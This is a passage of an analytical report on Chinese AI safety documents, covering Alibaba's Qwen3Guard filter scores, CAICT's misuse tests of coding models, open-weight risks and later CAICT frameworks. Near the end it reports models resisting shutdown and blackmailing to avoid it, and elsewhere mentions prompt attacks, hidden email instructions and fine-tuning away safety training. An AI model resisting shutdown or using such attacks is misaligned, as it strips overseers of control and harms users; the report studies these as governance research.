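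The team reports that its largest Qwen3Guard filter for whole texts averages an F1 score of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, against 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, with a maximum of 100. But the 90.0 average uses whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each set, and a company has to choose a mode before it knows which will do better. Using one mode throughout gives 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, both slightly below the rival. On English replies, Qwen3Guard stays ahead in either mode. The choice of mode matters far more in some other languages. On one set of Arabic prompts, the score falls from 88.4 in strict mode to 43.5 in loose mode.

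Qwen3Guard also has a category for "politically sensitive topics", which Alibaba defines as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, history or public figures. On Alibaba's own Chinese test prompts for this category, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 88.6 in strict mode, and no rival scores above 48.3. Alibaba wrote both the definition and the test, so the gap probably reflects a difference in policy as much as better detection.

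Outside papers mention the filters but do little to verify them. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which presents a competing filter, reprints Alibaba's published scores. *SalamahBench* (2026) uses the largest filter to judge the safety of Arabic models, so at least some researchers consider it good enough to rely on.

Publishing a filter also doesn't show that Alibaba uses it. Stanford CRFM found no disclosed defences against attacks in Alibaba's own products, such as its Quark assistant, although it gave Alibaba a point for the moderation service it offers other developers. The benchmarks for Qwen3Guard consist of prompts and replies, so they don't show whether it would catch an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email.

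### Misuse of coding models

A year after the report, CAICT tested some of its co-author's models. On 24 November 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). According to *AI Safety in China*, CAICT tested the models on turning text into code, code into other code, and code into text, and checked for malfunctions and misuse. It rated one model's risk "controllable", three low, nine medium and two high.

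Turning text into code produced the worst results. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. The models resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes 53.7% of the time.

These percentages pool the models of three developers, so none is specific to Qwen. The ratings vary enough that Alibaba's models could be among the best or the worst. The tests do show that malicious use, one of the report's 16 key risks, was a practical problem in a group that included Alibaba's models. CAICT wrote the 2024 report with Alibaba Cloud, so it wasn't a complete outsider, but the results are unflattering to the companies involved.

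### When users can download the weights

Alibaba released Qwen3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use them for. When it launched Qwen3, Alibaba counted over 300 million downloads of Qwen models and more than 100,000 derived models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. The 2024 report mostly reads as though one organisation controlled all four parts of a system. With downloaded weights, control is split:

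| Safeguard | Downloaded copy | Alibaba's hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Its effects remain in the weights | Same |
| Safety training | Included, but further training can weaken it | Included |
| Input and output filters | Only if the new operator adds them | Alibaba can run and update them |
| Account checks and rate limits | Only if the new operator adds them | Alibaba can enforce them |
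| Rules on use | The licence sets none | Alibaba's terms apply |
| Fixes after release | Alibaba can't change existing copies | Alibaba can replace the model |

A company that builds its email assistant on a downloaded copy of Qwen gets whatever safety training Alibaba gave that model, but has to supply the filters, permissions, logs and labels itself. Qwen3Guard, which is also free to download, would save it some work.

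People can get a model without safety training by fine-tuning a model to remove it or by using a base model that never had it. In an essay that *AI Safety in China* describes, Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warns that models fine-tuned to remove their safety training could make dangerous biological materials easier to obtain and reconstruct. The Qwen Team used base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base to generate unsafe replies for training its filters, because versions with safety training rarely produced them. Alibaba had also released that base model openly.

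Open weights also make outside testing easier. Researchers can run their own copy as often as they like, without an account that Alibaba could close. If Alibaba offers a Qwen model only through its own service, it keeps control of the filters and accounts, but outsiders depend much more on what it chooses to disclose. The results for Qwen3 wouldn't establish how safe such a model is, because its training data and safety training could be quite different.

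## The report's standing in Chinese discussion of AI safety

No company in China has to follow the report. In their preface, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT present it as the consensus of industry experts, so its authority depends on who those experts are and on CAICT's reputation.

CAICT's involvement adds considerably to the report's standing. Concordia AI describes CAICT as one of many influential government-backed think tanks, with perhaps the largest public output on AI governance among them. CAICT also tests models, and in April 2024 it launched the AI Safety Benchmark with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body that CAICT's ministry guides. The benchmark covers content, data security and ethics, with some questions on hazardous chemicals and on whether a model shows hostility to humanity. CAICT also has a central role in writing national AI standards.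 AI companies in China therefore have practical reasons to know CAICT's recommendations, even when nobody enforces them.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) gives a further reason to take voluntary texts from this circle seriously. In 2019 and 2020, CAICT officials led AIIA working groups that drafted recommendations and an industry pledge, which Singer says became the foundation for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

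The precedent only partly fits the 2024 report. The AIIA is not among the report's authors or contributors, and CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, not to the Cyberspace Administration, which is China's lead AI regulator.

### Whom it speaks for

The 31 contributors include three Alibaba companies, Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, and three companies from the China Telecom group. Baidu, Tencent and SenseTime, which all develop large models, also contributed, as did the video platform Kuaishou and the phone maker Honor. About 14 contributors mainly sell security products, including 360, Qi-Anxin, NSFOCUS, Venustech and Topsec. The Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed through its Institute of Information Engineering, but no university took part.

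The report's contributors do not include Huawei, ByteDance, or four of China's best-known AI start-ups, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. The report therefore reflects a consensus mostly between large technology companies and the security industry, and does not represent the view of Chinese AI developers in general.

The list gives no reason for any company's absence, and absence is poor evidence that a company neglects safety. Zhipu had signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In *Large Model Safety and Practice from Multiple Perspectives*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), all at Zhipu, describe their approach to safety tests, value alignment and protection of the live service.

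### The half on using models for security

The contributor list helps explain why half of the report's subject is the use of large models in security work. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT survey 18 uses: 13 in network defence, two in data protection and three in content moderation.

Sorting alerts is one of the more developed uses. Security software produces more warnings than staff can read, and many are false. A large model can use context and past data to link warnings from the same attack and set aside likely false alarms. It then explains the remaining warnings and raises the priority of any that match a known serious threat. In phishing detection, a model checks for signs such as an urgent tone, a link that doesn't fit the message or lookalike characters in a web address. It can also explain to the recipient why the email is suspicious, which an ordinary spam filter usually doesn't do.

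The authors rate the maturity of each use from L1 to L4:

| Level | Uses | How the authors typically describe them |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Finding unknown software vulnerabilities; tracing attackers; detecting unknown threats; planning recovery | Research or early exploration |
| L2 | Code audit; managing firewall and similar policies; phishing detection; classifying data; moderating text, images and video, and audio | In use, with some results |
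| L3 | Threat intelligence; alert analysis; inspecting network traffic; automated response; checking apps for misuse of personal data | Products on the market, often inside larger security platforms |
| L4 | Writing incident reports; answering security questions | A feature of most or nearly all security models on sale |

The report doesn't define the levels. Judging by the descriptions, they measure how widely vendors offer a feature more than how well it works, since the report gives no accuracy figures for any of the 18.

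Some of the report's ratings also fit poorly with its text. It rates automated response L3, even though it says that large models call security tools too inaccurately and slowly to meet real needs in responding to attacks, and have had no notable effect there. It also rates app checking L3, but its only example is Zhiyu, CAICT's question-answering model, and answering questions falls some way short of detecting apps that break the rules.

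Many of the contributors sell the kinds of product under review, so they had an interest in a favourable survey. The security company 360 credits its own security model with helping it find nearly 40 vulnerabilities in large-model software. Still, the ratings aren't especially flattering. Only two uses reach the top level, and both are writing text for a person to read.

The 2024 report's low rating for finding vulnerabilities is badly out of date. It cited false alarms, weak explanations and difficulty with new kinds of attack. By January 2026, CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report (2025)* was describing Atlantis, a system that won a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA and took 45 minutes on average to find and repair a flaw without human help.

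### TC260's framework and Ant's white papers

The closest official counterpart is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which was published two weeks earlier and is also non-binding. It covers many of the same risks, including poisoned data, bias, hallucination, poor explainability and flaws in development tools, but it addresses frontier risks directly.

TC260 warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles. It recommends that developers keep sensitive data about such weapons out of their training sets and get better at tracing what their systems are used for. The first recommendation would have fitted easily into the Alibaba Cloud and CAICT report, which has a group of checks on training data, none of them about weapons.

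TC260 also describes a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans, but its countermeasures for this risk are less developed. The most relevant is a call for emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors, which might not help much against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

The 2024 report is more useful for everyday engineering than TC260's guidance. TC260's advice on robustness is limited to a clause about secure development standards, while Alibaba Cloud and CAICT name test datasets and describe several ways to change a prompt or retrain a model.

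That advantage shrank a year later, when version 2.0 of the framework came out on 15 September 2025. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, version 2.0 contains more than 30 measures for the stages from development to use, including a way to return to an earlier version of a model and checks for vulnerabilities in third-party tools. It also covers kill switches, the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons, and the possibility of AI becoming self-aware.

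The report also had competition from within industry. On 5 July 2024, Tsinghua University, Zhongguancun Laboratory, Ant Group and others released a white paper on large-model security practice, with a governance model and case studies. AntTech's *2024 Large Model Security Practice Whitepaper Unveiled at the World AI Conference* (2024) summarizes it. Ant wrote another white paper that year with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. According to AntTech's *2024 Generative Large Model Security Assessment White Paper Released* (2024), it reviews risks, ethical concerns and evaluation methods. Ant then also contributed to the Alibaba Cloud and CAICT report. A Chinese company looking for guidance in late 2024 could choose from several such documents and had no obligation to prefer this one.

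### The AIIA commitments

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which CAICT had drafted. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more open about risks and limitations, and research frontier safety.

Seven of the 17 signatories of the commitments had contributed to the September report: Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime, 360 and China Telecom's AI company. The other ten included DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, so the commitments represent China's model developers much better than the report does. Moonshot neither contributed to the report nor signed the commitments.

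The commitments have also had more visible follow-up. By July 2025, 18 companies had published 43 examples of what they were doing, and by January 2026 there were 22 signatories. CAICT has since suggested that sandbox tests and outside partners could help verify such disclosures, which implies that readers mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

Singer thinks the commitments resemble those from Seoul closely enough to show "a surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and Western developers. An important difference, he notes, is that companies at Seoul promised to set thresholds for severe risks and plan what they would do on reaching them, while the Chinese text calls for "realistic safety risk baselines" and covers data, infrastructure and open-source models in more detail.

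China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

The September report supports that objection. Its section on text moderation describes a hypothetical article that seems harmless but implies an extreme political position. The report proposes that a large model recognise the hidden meaning and trigger moderation before the article misleads the public. It classes this as *anquan*, along with stopping malware. Western and Chinese engineers who agree completely about malware could still disagree about whether such moderation makes anyone safer.

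### CAICT's later reports

CAICT published three more reports on AI in December 2024. Concordia AI grouped them with the September report as addressing weapons misuse and loss of control, a description that is wrong for the September report alone.

The description does fit CAICT's *AI Risk Governance Report* (2024), one of the three from December. The report says that people may misuse AI's capabilities for nuclear and biochemical weapons, threatening all of humanity. As evidence, it wrongly states that OpenAI had acknowledged the highest level of risk in this area for its o1 model. Singer notes that the rating was "medium".

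The December report also gives a method for setting priorities, which the September one lacks. A company first estimates how likely a risk is and how much harm it could do. It then compares the result with the level of risk it will accept, taking account of the law, industry standards and the setting in which it will use the system. If the risk is far above that level, it has high priority, and the company may have to delay or cancel deployment. For lesser risks, the company can reduce the danger, buy insurance or monitor the risk. Because the company chooses the acceptable level itself, it could easily choose one that suits its own interests.

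In November 2025 CAICT published its own ranking of risks, based on severity, likelihood and technological maturity. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence a medium-to-low priority. CAICT considered the potential harm very high but the near-term likelihood low and the technology immature. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium, because they are likely and the technology already exists, even though each does less harm.

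This makes clear how to classify an unlikely catastrophe, which the September report's two categories did not. Whether the classification is right depends on how far ahead one looks. If preparing for loss of control takes many years, a low chance of it happening soon is a weak reason to delay. CAICT partly accepts this, since it calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The November report doesn't discuss weapons misuse at all. Concordia AI found this surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the danger. CAICT's position has therefore moved back and forth since 2024:

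| Document | Help with weapons | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud and CAICT, September 2024 | Not named | One clause on humans' ability to intervene |
| TC260 framework 1.0, September 2024 | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; missiles | A possible future risk |
| AIIA commitments, December 2024 | Not named | "Uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, as a subject for research |
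| CAICT risk governance report, December 2024 | Nuclear and biochemical weapons | Mostly in summaries of international documents |
| TC260 framework 2.0, September 2025 | Knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons | AI self-awareness; kill switches |
| CAICT safety report, November 2025 | Not discussed | Medium-to-low priority |
| CAICT governance report, January 2026 | Biochemical weapons, with a probability that is hard to calculate | Experiments in which models resisted shutdown |

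CAICT's January 2026 report discusses loss of control more concretely than its other reports. It cites Palisade Research's finding that OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in seven of 100 tests, and experiments in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The report also acknowledges that it cannot predict how the technology will develop, and that its view of the risks will have to keep changing.

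Standards work in 2026 has concentrated on AI agents. TC260 made agent safety one of six priorities in its plan for the year. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a proposal for eight agent standards, six of them for the next year or two. The proposal deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, but it also suggests limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

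CAICT has opened its first round of 2026 safety assessments to companies that register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that wants CAICT's judgement on a current model can now ask for a test, and will learn more from it than from the 2024 report's list of safeguards.

### Signs of influence

There is little direct evidence that the report shaped Chinese discussion of AI safety. Concordia AI summarised it twice, in its autumn 2024 newsletter and in its review of that year, so specialists outside China knew of it. Citations would be most likely in CAICT's own later work, but neither its December 2024 report on risk governance nor its January 2026 report cites it. The January 2026 report lists four earlier CAICT publications that it builds on, from 2021, 2022 and 2024, but not this one, although Alibaba was among the organisations that helped with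 the 2026 report.

Part of the explanation may be that CAICT's security institute co-wrote the September 2024 report, while its AI institute produced the December one. A full search of standards and academic papers might still find citations, and people who worked on the report may have used its ideas in other projects without mentioning it.

Similar wording is weak evidence of influence. Ant's July 2024 white paper, for example, has a framework built around security, reliability and controllability, and the September report sets almost the same goals for large models. But Alibaba Cloud and CAICT say they took the formula from China's national strategy, so they didn't need to copy Ant. Later documents could also have taken it from the national strategy.
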